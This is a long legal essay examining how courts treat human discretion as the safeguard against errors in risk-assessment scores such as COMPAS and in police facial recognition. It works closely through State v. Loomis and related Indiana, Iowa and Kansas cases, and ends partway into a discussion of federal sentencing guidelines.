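# Human discretion as the legal safeguard for risk scores and facial recognition in court

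## How a score or face match reaches an official, and the argument courts build on it

Courts, probation services and police forces use software to estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another offence or miss a court date, and to suggest whose face appears in a picture. A judge may read the estimate before passing sentence, and a police officer may act on the suggestion by stopping someone in the street or asking for an arrest warrant. People affected by such decisions have challenged them in American and European courts, and judges have often answered that the software decided nothing, because an official remained free to reject what it produced. How well that freedom protects people depends partly on what the official is shown and on what it would take to notice a mistake in it.

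### How a risk score is made

A risk score is a number or band that ranks a person's likelihood of an outcome by comparison with a group. COMPAS, a proprietary risk and needs assessment used in Wisconsin, is the most important one in the case law. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), from its developer, Northpointe, compares it to car insurance. An insurer cannot know whether a given driver will crash, but it can use data on many drivers to identify which characteristics are associated with claims and set premiums accordingly. COMPAS similarly scores a person using their questionnaire answers and criminal record.

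Take its scale for violent reoffending, which has five inputs. The software multiplies each by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

raw score = (w1 × history of violence) + (w2 × history of noncompliance) + (w3 × problems with work and education) − (w4 × current age) − (w5 × age at first arrest)

Each item's weight reflects how strongly it was associated with new offences against people in Northpointe's data. Age counts for a lot. In Northpointe's example, a man of 51, first arrested at 33, scores only 3 out of 10 for risk of future violence, even though his arrests for assault, domestic violence and weapons offences put him in the top tenth for history of violence. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score 8. Someone never arrested for violence can score medium or high if they are young, unemployed and have a poor record of complying with supervision. The calculation leaves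 out the offence that brought the person to court.

The raw score would mean nothing to a judge (in Northpointe's national sample of 7,381 people it ran from about −4 to just under 2), so the software converts it to a number from 1 to 10. The number shows which tenth of a comparison group, which Northpointe calls the norm group, the score falls in. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A small difference in the raw score can change the risk category. On the national figures, −1.3 converts to a 7, which is medium, and −1.1 to an 8, which is high.

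A band of this sort ranks a defendant against a comparison group. A 4 means that about 60 per cent of the group look riskier and 30 per cent less risky; it does not give the share of people with a 4 who go on to reoffend. The rank also depends on which group the agency chooses. Northpointe offered eight, divided by sex and by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or a mixture). In a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, Wisconsin corrections officials set out to pick the best group for their own assessments; until then they had compared everyone with the mixed group. An administrative choice that the sentencing judge may never hear about could therefore put the same defendant, giving the same answers, in a different band.

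Northpointe is fairly candid about the limits of its scales, telling practitioners that they identify groups of high-risk offenders and "not a particular high-risk individual". Its usual measure of accuracy is the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who got into trouble again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the studies that Northpointe tabulates range from 0.65 to 0.74. By the company's own figures, then, the scale puts such a pair in the wrong order roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* also tells supervisors to expect staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the computer does not take into account, and to encourage them to override it and record why. That figure is an expectation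 rather than a count of actual overrides, and it concerns corrections staff. A judge usually sees the score later, in the presentence report that corrections staff prepare for sentencing. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) is a manual about that step.

### How a face match is made

A face match is a report by software that two facial images are similar enough to pass a set threshold or rank high on a list. It does not prove identity. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), an English Court of Appeal judgment on police cameras, describes the process in six stages that fit most systems. The police compile a database of known faces, and a camera captures a new image. The software finds the faces in that image, turns each one into a set of numbers (a template), and compares the template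 with those in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, with a higher score meaning a more likely match, and the software reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

A lower threshold raises more false alarms, while a higher one misses more people who are in the database. The manufacturer generally suggests a value, but most systems let the police change it to whatever they like. *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019), the earlier judgment in the same litigation, notes that manufacturers commonly suggest thresholds intended to give a false alarm rate of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the threshold as a way for the system's owner to carry out a policy. The owner's choice of threshold therefore helps determine whether two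 faces count as a "match".

When police search a large collection for an unknown face, they often set no meaningful score threshold and ask for a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces. Grother illustrates the difference with eight faces whose scores range from 3.142 to 0.016. A threshold of zero sends all eight to a human reviewer, while a threshold of 3.0 sends only the top face and excludes the runner-up, which scored 2.998. An older NIST report describes the long list as an investigational mode, which assumes that an agency has trained examiners to review perhaps dozens of images per search.

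The software ranks the faces in its database, so someone always comes first, even if the person in the picture is not there. Grother makes the person's presence in the database one of the conditions for a successful search. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of a woman suing over her arrest, describes a Detroit search of arrest photographs that returned 73 candidates, although nobody knew whether the offender had ever been arrested in Michigan. If she had not, all 73 were wrong. The ACLU was arguing for one side, but this point follows from logic.

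Larger databases produce more false matches. If every pair of strangers carries the same small risk of a false match, NIST's formula multiplies that risk by the number of people enrolled to give the rate of false positives in a search. If the risk is one in a million, searching 500,000 photographs would produce about one false match for every two searches. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, so the same risk would produce sixteen or seventeen false matches per search. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss more true matches. The remaining false matches will tend to be people who look like the suspect, so a human reviewer will find them hard to rule out. Blurred images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels can score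 highly against a stranger's face.

### Stored photographs and live cameras

The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes how police search stored photographs after a crime. Officers gather footage from security cameras, phones or doorbells and send the face they want to identify to a trained colleague, who compares it with custody photographs. All forces in England and Wales do this, thousands of times a month. An operator picks out a likely face and sends it to an investigator, who may use it in an application to a magistrate or judge. By then, usually only one name is left from the list of candidates. The ACLU complains that American investigators work from that name without having seen the dozens or hundreds of other candidates, many of whom might look just as much like the suspect.

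Live facial recognition instead compares the face of everyone who walks past with a short watchlist, which held between 400 and 800 people in the South Wales trials. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the system used in London, which deletes a passer-by's biometric data at once if they match nobody. If the score reaches the threshold, the system alerts officers, who examine the two images and decide what, if anything, to do. According to POST, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in March 2026.

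Even a short list can produce many mistakes when the crowd is large, because the system compares every face with every entry. South Wales Police scanned about 21,500 faces at one rugby international in 2017. With a list of 800 and the same one-in-a-million risk per comparison, that crowd would produce about 17 false alerts. The officer who receives an alert also has less evidence than a detective. There may be no crime scene or witness, only two pictures and a person about to walk out of range.

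### Retained and exercised discretion

The word "discretion" has two meanings that are easily confused. Retained discretion is an official's formal power to depart from a tool's output. Exercised discretion is the official's own weighing of the case, which could have led to a different result.

Imagine two judges with the same presentence report, which gives a 22-year-old defendant an 8 for violent reoffending. The first reads the file, sees that the defendant's youth accounts for much of the score, weighs a steady job against it, and decides that the victim's injuries still call for prison. The second imposes prison because of the score alone. Both were free to choose probation, but only the first exercised that discretion by weighing the facts of the case.

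The second judge need not be lazy or cynical to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, whose 2010 review the ACLU quotes, describe it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing," meaning that the person uses the output as a shortcut and stops looking. An official with this bias still has every formal power to disagree. Agreement with the tool does not reveal the bias, because a careful official using a good tool would also agree with it most of the time.

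### The argument in four premises

Put in full, the reasoning by which courts move from an official's freedom to the lawfulness of the decision runs like this:

1. The tool's output binds nobody.
2. An official makes the decision after weighing other material.
3. That official can recognise a wrong output and reject it.
4. If the official had not done so, the record would show it.

Therefore an error in the tool does not by itself make the decision unlawful.

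The argument is respectable, since the law treats other fallible sources in much the same way. An informant's mistake, for example, does not invalidate an arrest for which the police had good independent grounds. Accepting the argument also makes a court's work easier, because the judge need not decide how accurate the software is or order a company to disclose its code.

The premises need very different kinds of proof, however. Anyone can confirm that an output binds nobody by reading the statute or the police policy, which establishes that officials retain discretion. Whether an official weighed other material depends on what one person did on one day, and the record can show a failure to weigh the case only if somebody wrote down how the output figured in the decision. Whether officials can recognise a wrong output is a question about people in general, and the answer may well differ between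 the two tools. A face match is either right or wrong about who someone is, and a detective can often find out which, for instance by learning that the suspect was in another city at the time. A risk score can't be checked this way. An official can catch a false entry in the record or notice something the questionnaire missed. But a person who scores 8 and never offends again has not shown that the 8 was mistaken, since Northpointe claims only that people with high scores reoffend more often as a group.

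Courts rarely state the argument this fully. More often they mention the official's freedom to disagree and leave the rest unstated. Haddon-Cave and Swift, describing the technology, simply call the use of the human eye "an important safeguard". The four premises are a reconstruction, and some judges who rely on the conclusion might not accept all of them.

The argument arises in four areas of law. In American sentencing, it bears on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and *State v. Loomis* made it a rule that a score must not be determinative. It bears on probable cause, the factual basis that the US Fourth Amendment requires for an arrest or a warrant, when police say that a face match was only an investigative lead and that their own inquiries supplied the grounds. In European and UK data protection law, it helps to settle whether a decision was solely automated,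 meaning that it had significant effects and too little human involvement. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, it bears on whether an interference with private life is "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules with foreseeable effects and some protection against arbitrary use. Discretion can also count against the police under the Convention. The claimants before Holgate and Farbey objected that the London policy left individual officers too much choice about where to put the cameras.

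## State v. Loomis: a risk score that must not be determinative

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, arguing that he was the driver. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. The judge mentioned his COMPAS scores when explaining his prison sentence. Loomis challenged that remark, which led to the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, with an opinion written by Bradley (2016).

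### The plea, the scores and the sentence

Loomis pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The State dismissed the other three but "read them in", a Wisconsin practice that lets a judge consider dismissed charges when choosing a sentence within the maximum for the offences admitted. That maximum was seventeen and a half years for Loomis.

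The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report also carried a warning from the Department of Corrections. Scores could help identify people who would benefit from treatment and the problems that supervision should address, but the Department did not intend them to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the high scores as factors in choosing the appropriate sentence.

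Judge Scott Horne sentenced Loomis that August, telling him that the COMPAS assessment identified him as a high risk to the community. "I'm ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime," Horne said, and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" all suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. Horne imposed four years for fleeing, with two in confinement and two under supervision after release, and seven years for the vehicle offence, with four in confinement and three under supervision. The terms ran consecutively, for a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

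Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In January 2015 his lawyer called David Thompson, a forensic psychologist, who testified that COMPAS was designed to help corrections departments allocate resources. He said a judge does not know how the software compares a defendant with other people, or even which state those people come from. Judge Horne refused. He explained that he had used the assessment to corroborate his own findings, and that "the sentence would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned it.

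### Trade secrecy and gender

Loomis argued that due process barred judges from considering the risk scores at all, because he could not check their accuracy, they described a group rather than him, and they took account of his sex.

Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe treats the weights inside COMPAS as a trade secret, so Loomis compared himself to the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), whom a judge had sentenced to death partly because of confidential pages that the defence never saw. Bradley thought the comparison imperfect. Loomis and Horne had the same copy of the assessment, which listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record. The answers included twelve previous arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer, or argued that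 other facts showed the scores were mistaken.

This protects a defendant against a clerical error but does little about a badly chosen weight, because nobody in the courtroom knew the weights. Rosenberg (2016), in the *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, quoted a manual in which the Department of Corrections reminded its assessors that their training had not covered how a given answer affects the result. The State's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), fairly responded to the complaint about secrecy in their *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* that researchers can test a tool without its formula by following people whose scores they know and counting how many reoffend.

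Such studies had mixed results. A New York study from 2012 found the general scale satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers in California had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among that state's prisoners. A later California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of its own population. Bradley reported all this but said she could not judge the science. Even a study of thousands of people cannot show whether one defendant's score describes him accurately.

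The parties disagreed about how the software uses gender. Loomis argued that it treats being male as a risk factor. The State said that it asks everyone the same questions, then compares men with men and women with women. Schimel and Remington used height to explain why this might help Loomis. A six-foot man is slightly taller than average in a group of men who average 5 feet 10 inches, and much taller than average in a mixed group that averages 5 feet 8. If men reoffend more often than women, comparing Loomis only with men would have lowered his scores.

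Bradley did not decide which account was right. She held that including gender makes the tool more accurate, and noted that Loomis had brought no equal protection claim. She found that he had not proved that Horne relied on gender, since Horne had given several reasons for the sentence. On that reasoning, a defendant who objects to a factor in the score must first show that the score affected the sentence.

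### Discretion as the answer to group data

The court gave its fullest explanation of how judges should use a score when it answered the objection about groups. Wisconsin law requires a sentence fitted to the individual offender and crime, but COMPAS compares a person with a group. Bradley accepted that it does, as Northpointe itself concedes, and agreed that a sentence would raise a due process problem if the score were "the determinative factor".

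Her solution was to rely on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score. Citing guidance that encourages corrections staff to override scores, she wrote that staff should disregard any score that does not fit the other facts, and that likewise "we expect that circuit courts will exercise discretion" with each defendant. On this view, the score helps to individualise a sentence by giving the judge one more thing to weigh. She also quoted *State v. Samsa* (2015), in which Wisconsin's court of appeals had described COMPAS as merely one tool, which a judge may use in part and reject in part.

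The comparison between staff and judges is weaker than it looks because an assessor who overrides a score works from an interview and a criminal file, while a judge may see little more than three bars and a list of answers. The expectation that judges will exercise discretion sets a legal standard but doesn't show that they meet it, and Bradley cited no evidence of how often Wisconsin judges depart from a score.

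Some judges do depart from risk scores. According to the *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015), the trial judge in *Samsa* rejected an assessment that rated the defendant low risk, although the defence wanted the court to follow it. That decision hurt the defendant. The power to reject scores protects people from high scores only if judges also use it to reject those.

### The limits and the written cautions

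Bradley allowed judges to treat a COMPAS score as a relevant factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether an offender can live safely and effectively under supervision in the community, and setting the terms of probation or supervision. She also adopted the Department's warning as law, so a judge may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. She added, as a corollary, that the score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

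Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now warn the judge about its accuracy. Paragraph 66 of the opinion lists four cautions:

1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to prevent disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
2. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
3. Some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
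4. Agencies must constantly monitor such tools and recalibrate them as populations change.

When Bradley set out the notice's contents later in the opinion, she added that the scores identify groups, not individuals, and that the developers intended COMPAS for corrections departments, not sentencing. She wanted officials to revise the notice as new research appeared.

The limits are hard to apply. For someone in Loomis's position, a finding that supervision in the community would be unsafe is a decision to imprison. The score may count for something if the judge treats the question as one about supervision, but if the judge treats it as one about imprisonment, the score apparently may not "determine" the answer, and the opinion leaves the meaning of that word uncertain. Bradley quoted with approval a principle from the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves state judges,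 that a score should be neither an aggravating nor a mitigating factor in the severity of a sentence. That principle would exclude the score altogether. Schimel and Remington read the Department's warning much more loosely, to mean only that a judge could not imprison someone on the score alone.

Bradley applied the same test to every limit. She concluded that COMPAS "was not determinative" of whether Loomis went to prison, how severe his sentence was, or whether the authorities could supervise him safely in the community. One limit might have kept the score out of the decision to imprison, but under her test the score could contribute to that decision as long as it did not determine it.

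### A factor that decides and a factor that contributes

A contributing factor is something a judge weighs, while a determinative factor decides the outcome. But one of several factors can still decide the outcome if the others leave the judge undecided.

Suppose Judge Adams and Judge Baker have identical files showing a serious crime, a bad record and a high risk score. Adams decides on prison after reading about the crime and the record, then sees the score and feels more confident. Baker is torn between prison and probation, and chooses prison because of the score. Both judges can truthfully list all three factors and say that the crime and the record independently support a prison sentence, even though Baker might have chosen probation without the score.

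Whether Baker has broken the rule depends on which part of the Bradley opinion one reads. Near the beginning, Bradley reasons that the score was not determinative because Horne explained that other independent factors supported his use of it. Baker passes that test but fails the one suggested near the end, where Bradley relies on Horne's statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. A court can apply the first test by judging from a transcript whether the remaining reasons are good enough in law, but to apply the second it needs to know what the judge would have done in a hearing that never took place.

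### The evidence that Horne's sentence did not depend on the score

Horne's remarks at sentencing don't show whether the risk assessment tools made a difference. He gave the seriousness of the crime and the risk of reoffending as his reasons for refusing probation. For the risk of reoffending, he cited Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the tools, without ranking them.

The rest of the hearing gives some support to the judge's later account. The *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Wall, Blanco and colleagues) describes how the judge reviewed Loomis's criminal history at length, as well as his patchy employment, his treatment needs and the gravity of the offence, before mentioning that COMPAS rated him a high risk. Loomis had also been under supervision at the time of the incident. On these facts, many judges would have sent him to prison without seeing a COMPAS score.

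Bradley went further than this evidence allowed when she concluded that Horne gave COMPAS "little or no weight". Neither side had argued that in her court. The State had argued at the 2015 hearing that Horne did not rely on COMPAS, but on appeal Schimel and Remington accepted that he "did rely" on it and defended the reliance as proper. The main direct evidence for "little or no weight" was Horne's own statement, made nearly seventeen months after he passed sentence, in a ruling on whether that sentence should stand. There is no reason to think him insincere, but people are poor judges of how they would have decided without something they had already read, and a judge in Horne's position has an obvious interest in the answer.

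Horne also said that the score "reinforced" what the other factors suggested, so it carried some weight in his decision. The 21 answers attached to the report concerned Loomis's criminal record, which Horne had already considered for himself, so COMPAS was largely counting the same arrests and failures on supervision again. This overlap makes it more believable that Horne learned nothing new from the score, but it also makes the score's agreement with him weak confirmation that he was right.

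Bradley mentioned two other pieces of evidence. Loomis's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS. This concession establishes that the other factors could lawfully support the sentence, but not that they produced it. Bradley also reasoned that Horne knew the limits on using scores because the presentence report contained the Department's warning. But Rosenberg had quoted Horne as saying at an earlier hearing, in July 2014, that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS. That is close to the use the Department had warned against, and Bradley did not discuss the remark.

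Three years earlier, the same court had been much less trusting of a trial judge's assurances. In *State v. Travis*, everyone at a sentencing hearing wrongly believed that the law required at least five years' confinement, and the trial judge later called the mistake harmless. Abrahamson (2013), in *State v. Lamont L. Travis*, explained that a judge has relied on information if he or she gave it "explicit attention" or "specific consideration", so that it formed part of the basis for the sentence. The court ordered a new hearing. According to the summary in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2013), it held that an appeal court should look to the sentencing transcript and is not bound by a trial judge's later assurance that the sentence would have been the same. Other grounds that might have justified the sentence were irrelevant once the judge had relied on false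 information.

Rosenberg pressed these points on Loomis's behalf, and he had a good case on the transcript alone, because Horne explicitly listed the assessment among his reasons. Bradley cited *Travis* for the right to accurate information but did not explain why its caution about later assurances should not apply. The cases can reasonably be distinguished, because a defendant must prove that information was inaccurate before reliance on it becomes an issue. Both sides in *Travis* agreed that the information was false, but Loomis never proved that his scores were inaccurate, partly because Northpointe kept the calculation secret.

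Bradley also relied on Horne's assurance to excuse him for not considering the new cautions, which did not exist when he sentenced Loomis. She reasoned that the cautions are meant partly to stop judges from giving scores too much weight, and Horne had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The result may well have been right for Loomis, given his record. The method is more worrying, because it would also have upheld Judge Baker's sentence if Baker had later given the same assurance and sincerely believed it.

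### Two concurring opinions

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but was concerned about the majority's wording. The court of appeals had asked whether due process prohibits judges from "relying on" COMPAS, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015) reports. The majority answered that judges may "consider" it, but sometimes used the two terms interchangeably. Roggensack used dictionary definitions to distinguish them. To consider is to observe, contemplate or weigh, while to rely is to depend on something or place full confidence in it. She concluded that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but that relying on one for the sentence imposed would violate due process.

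The distinction is sensible in principle and close to the one between a contributing factor and a determinative one. It has the same weakness as a test, because a judge's words in court seldom reveal which of the two took place. In *Loomis*, the State told the court that Horne had relied on COMPAS, while Roggensack, looking at the same hearing, found that he had "merely mentioned" it in passing. A judge can therefore stay within Roggensack's rule by choosing the right wording.

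Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who had written *Travis*, joined the majority opinion, which requires a judge to explain the factors other than the score. She would also have required the judge to assess on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. She acknowledged that trial judges are busy, but saw this as part of their ordinary duty to explain how they exercise discretion, and thought it would give appeal courts something meaningful to review. Her requirement would have forced Horne to say at sentencing, before anyone challenged him, what he thought three high risk scores added to a long criminal record, though it would not have exposed an insincere judge. No other justice joined her opinion.

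She also criticised her own court for refusing, without giving a reason and over her dissent, Northpointe's offer to file a brief explaining COMPAS. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool works and got few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The briefs also suggest that the court needed help. Thompson, the only expert to testify, believed that the risk bars depended on just three things: current age, age at first offence and criminal history. Schimel and Remington replied that he was wrong, and Northpointe's published account of the violence scale supports them. If the expert witness and the justices struggled to understand the tool, a trial judge with a full calendar may not know when to reject it.

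### Whether judges can follow the warnings

In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, called the decision one of the most sophisticated judicial treatments of risk assessment so far. But he doubted that its instructions would change much. Despite the court's rule that scores must not be determinative, he said, a high one will "of course" make a defendant much less likely to get a minimum sentence or avoid prison, all else being equal. Thompson had made a similar point at the 2015 hearing, saying that it is easy for a judge to be "swayed by the ink at the top of the COMPAS report", where the bar charts are. Rosenberg quoted that passage to the supreme court.

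Another problem with the cautions is that even a judge who reads them carefully cannot tell how wary to be. Suppose that a Black defendant scores 8 and the notice mentions studies suggesting that such tools overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. The judge cannot work out from this whether the score should be 7, 4 or still 8. Nor can the judge tell from the warning about the missing Wisconsin study whether the national comparison makes local defendants look better or worse. A conscientious judge may end up using the score as before, with less confidence in it. The court had no experiments or sentencing data to show whether warnings and scores change what judges do.

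The best defence of the ruling is that Wisconsin judges have to predict what a defendant will do even without a score, because they must consider the need to protect the public. Schimel and Remington argued that a judge without a tool falls back on intuition, and cited research in which statistical tools combined with professional judgement predicted better than judgement alone. Even Thompson agreed with that in general, although he wanted courts to use other instruments. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court had allowed psychiatrists to testify about future dangerousness, and defendants cannot inspect how a psychiatrist weighs each factor either. If the score were banned, judges would still make predictions, but without the part that researchers can test. A ban would also deprive low-risk defendants of some of their best evidence for staying out of prison.

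This is a strong argument for showing judges the scores, but it gives less support to the way the court decided the case. A score can improve sentencing only if judges sometimes impose a different sentence because of it. Bradley praised COMPAS for giving courts more complete information, then upheld the sentence on the basis that the information had made no difference. These positions are consistent, since a useful tool may add nothing in a particular case. The harder case is one in which a high score changes the sentence but the judge also has other respectable reasons for it, and the court avoided that case by accepting Horne's account.

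### The petition to the US Supreme Court

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, and in March 2017 the justices invited the federal government to give its opinion. Wall and colleagues advised them to refuse. They accepted in their brief that risk scores at sentencing raise "novel constitutional questions" that might deserve the Court's attention one day. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017) reports that they considered this a poor case for answering those questions, partly because Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes and partly because both Horne and the state supreme court had concluded that the sentence would have been the same without it. The government's lawyers had not been able to read the presentence report or the COMPAS assessment, which state law keeps sealed,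 so they relied on the Wisconsin court's description of them.

The U.S. Supreme Court denied the petition on 26 June 2017. Such a denial does not endorse the lower court's ruling. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS denies Loomis petition* (2017) said that another case would have to settle whether due process limits the use of secret algorithms in sentencing.

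## Whether a number that binds nobody can still be a legal influence

The case for relying on official discretion starts from the fact that a tool's output binds nobody. This was true of Loomis's scores and is true of most risk scores in American courtrooms, but judges disagree about what follows from it. Some state courts have treated a score's advisory status as a reason to leave its use to the trial judge. The US Supreme Court has held that advisory numbers can affect punishment enough to trigger a constitutional ban. Canada's highest court has held a prison service responsible for the quality of scores that were only one factor in its decisions.

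### State courts that leave the score to the judge

The Indiana Supreme Court approved of risk scores in an early ruling, *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik had admitted receiving stolen property and being a habitual offender. The probation department gave him a high-risk score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which rates a person's risk of reoffending and need for services. A second tool, the SASSI, indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The trial judge mentioned both results twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

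Justice Dickson, writing for a unanimous court, held that such tools "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. A score cannot count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or determine the overall length of a sentence. It may help the judge decide how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend some or all of it. This distinction protects offenders less than it seems to, because suspension changes how long they may spend in custody. If the judge had suspended four of Malenchik's six years, his sentence would still have been six years, but he would have faced two years in custody instead of four.

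The court reporter had left out some punctuation, so the transcript did not show whether the trial judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high according to the LSIR and the SASSI" or had cited the tools only as a guide to what treatment Malenchik needed. Dickson admitted this uncertainty but upheld the sentence because the judge had given plenty of other reasons, including a long record and an offence committed on probation. He trusted trial judges to give the tools "appropriate weight".

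Besides relying on discretion, Dickson found both tools reliable enough for sentencing, citing published research and the tools' own manuals. But the LSI-R manual, which he quoted, states that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Indiana, so the prosecution did not have to prove the tools' reliability to the trial judge. On the day it decided *Malenchik*, the court also took up the appeal of a man who wanted his relatively low score to count in his favour, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010). Under the *Malenchik* rule, the score could not count as a mitigating circumstance.

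The Wisconsin Court of Appeals relied on discretion to uphold a sentence based partly on a disputed reading of COMPAS. Jordan Samsa, who had no criminal record, pleaded no contest to third-degree sexual assault of a 14-year-old. COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending low, and the presentence report recommended probation with a year in jail. But COMPAS also has scales for "criminogenic needs", such as unstable housing or criminal friends, which show where an offender may need help. Samsa had high scores on several of these scales. The judge called them "off the charts", decided that Samsa was a poor risk, and imposed the maximum of five years' confinement and five years' supervision, one year more of each than the prosecution had requested.

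In *State v. Jordan John Samsa* (2014), Samsa's lawyers produced a report, based on COMPAS training materials, which warned that reading the needs scales without the risk level could give an inaccurate picture of risk. Judge Hoover of the Wisconsin Court of Appeals took this as a claim that a judge's discretion must yield to the tool, which he called "an untenable position". That does not quite answer Samsa, since a judge may be free to reject a low risk score and still be wrong to reject it on the basis of charts that measure something else. The trial judge had a respectable reply, because the presentence report described the needs as those "most likely to affect future criminal behavior" and recommended other tools for predicting sexual offences. Hoover could have decided whether that reply was right, but he relied instead on the principle that a judge may use COMPAS selectively, which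 Bradley later quoted in *Loomis*. She left his ruling in place, while noting that the *Samsa* court had not faced the due process questions.

### Iowa and Kansas after *Loomis*

The risk score looks much more influential in the Iowa case of Montez Guise than it did in *Loomis*. Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking down his former girlfriend's door. Under the plea agreement, the prosecution recommended a suspended ten-year sentence with probation. The presentence report contained a single sentence about his Iowa Risk Revised assessment, which said that he should be supervised "at an intensive level". Guise had also broken the conditions of his release while awaiting sentence, so the judge had other grounds for her decision. But she told him that his risk level called for intensive supervision, added "So for that reason, I'm not accepting the plea agreement", and sent him to prison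 for up to ten years.

Iowa's court of appeals vacated the sentence because no legislation authorised using the tool at sentencing. On that view, a judge needs legal authority to use even a number that binds nobody. Iowa Appeals, a website that follows the state's appeal courts, reported that the court split 5–4 on the point in one of three related cases.

The Iowa Supreme Court then resolved all three cases without deciding whether the scores were lawful. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), Justice Wiggins held that the lower court should not have decided an issue Guise had never argued, and that Guise could not raise his due process claim on direct appeal because he had not objected at sentencing. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) reports the same outcome in the companion cases, *Gordon*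 and *Buesing*.

Justice Appel agreed with the result but was troubled by how little the sentencing judge had seen. Iowa courts do not admit a DNA match without the probability of a random match, and he thought risk assessments needed similar context. The law, he wrote, does not allow "mere conclusions to be mounted on spikes and paraded around our courtrooms". His comparison exposes a weakness in relying on discretion to protect people from a bad score. A judge who knows only that a tool recommended intensive supervision is free to disagree but has no basis in the report for doing so.

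In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a trial judge had denied a defendant due process by refusing to let him see the complete LSI-R assessment used in setting the terms of his probation. Dickson had required less disclosure in *Malenchik*. He rejected a complaint that defence lawyers did not receive the scoring sheets before sentencing, because he thought it was enough that defendants could see the results in the presentence report and argue against them.

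More recent Iowa decisions have not settled the constitutional question. In *State of Iowa v. Joseph Steven Tyler Harris* (Iowa Court of Appeals, 2025), the defendant also lost his challenge to a risk assessment because he had not preserved it for appeal. A month later, the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) ruled against Ryan Allen, who objected that his assessment counted his unemployment before prison although he now had a prison job. The court held that the judge had exercised discretion properly.

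In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the Iowa Court of Appeals considered a complaint that the trial judge had failed to recognise that he had discretion to consider the risk information. The court vacated the sentences. An appeal court can therefore check at least whether the judge knew he had discretion.

### Sentencing guidelines as an anchor

The US Supreme Court has examined the influence of a non-binding number most closely in cases about the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which convert facts about an offence and an offender into a range of months in prison. Unlike a risk score, the range is a recommended punishment, but it has been only advisory since *United States v. Booker* (2005).

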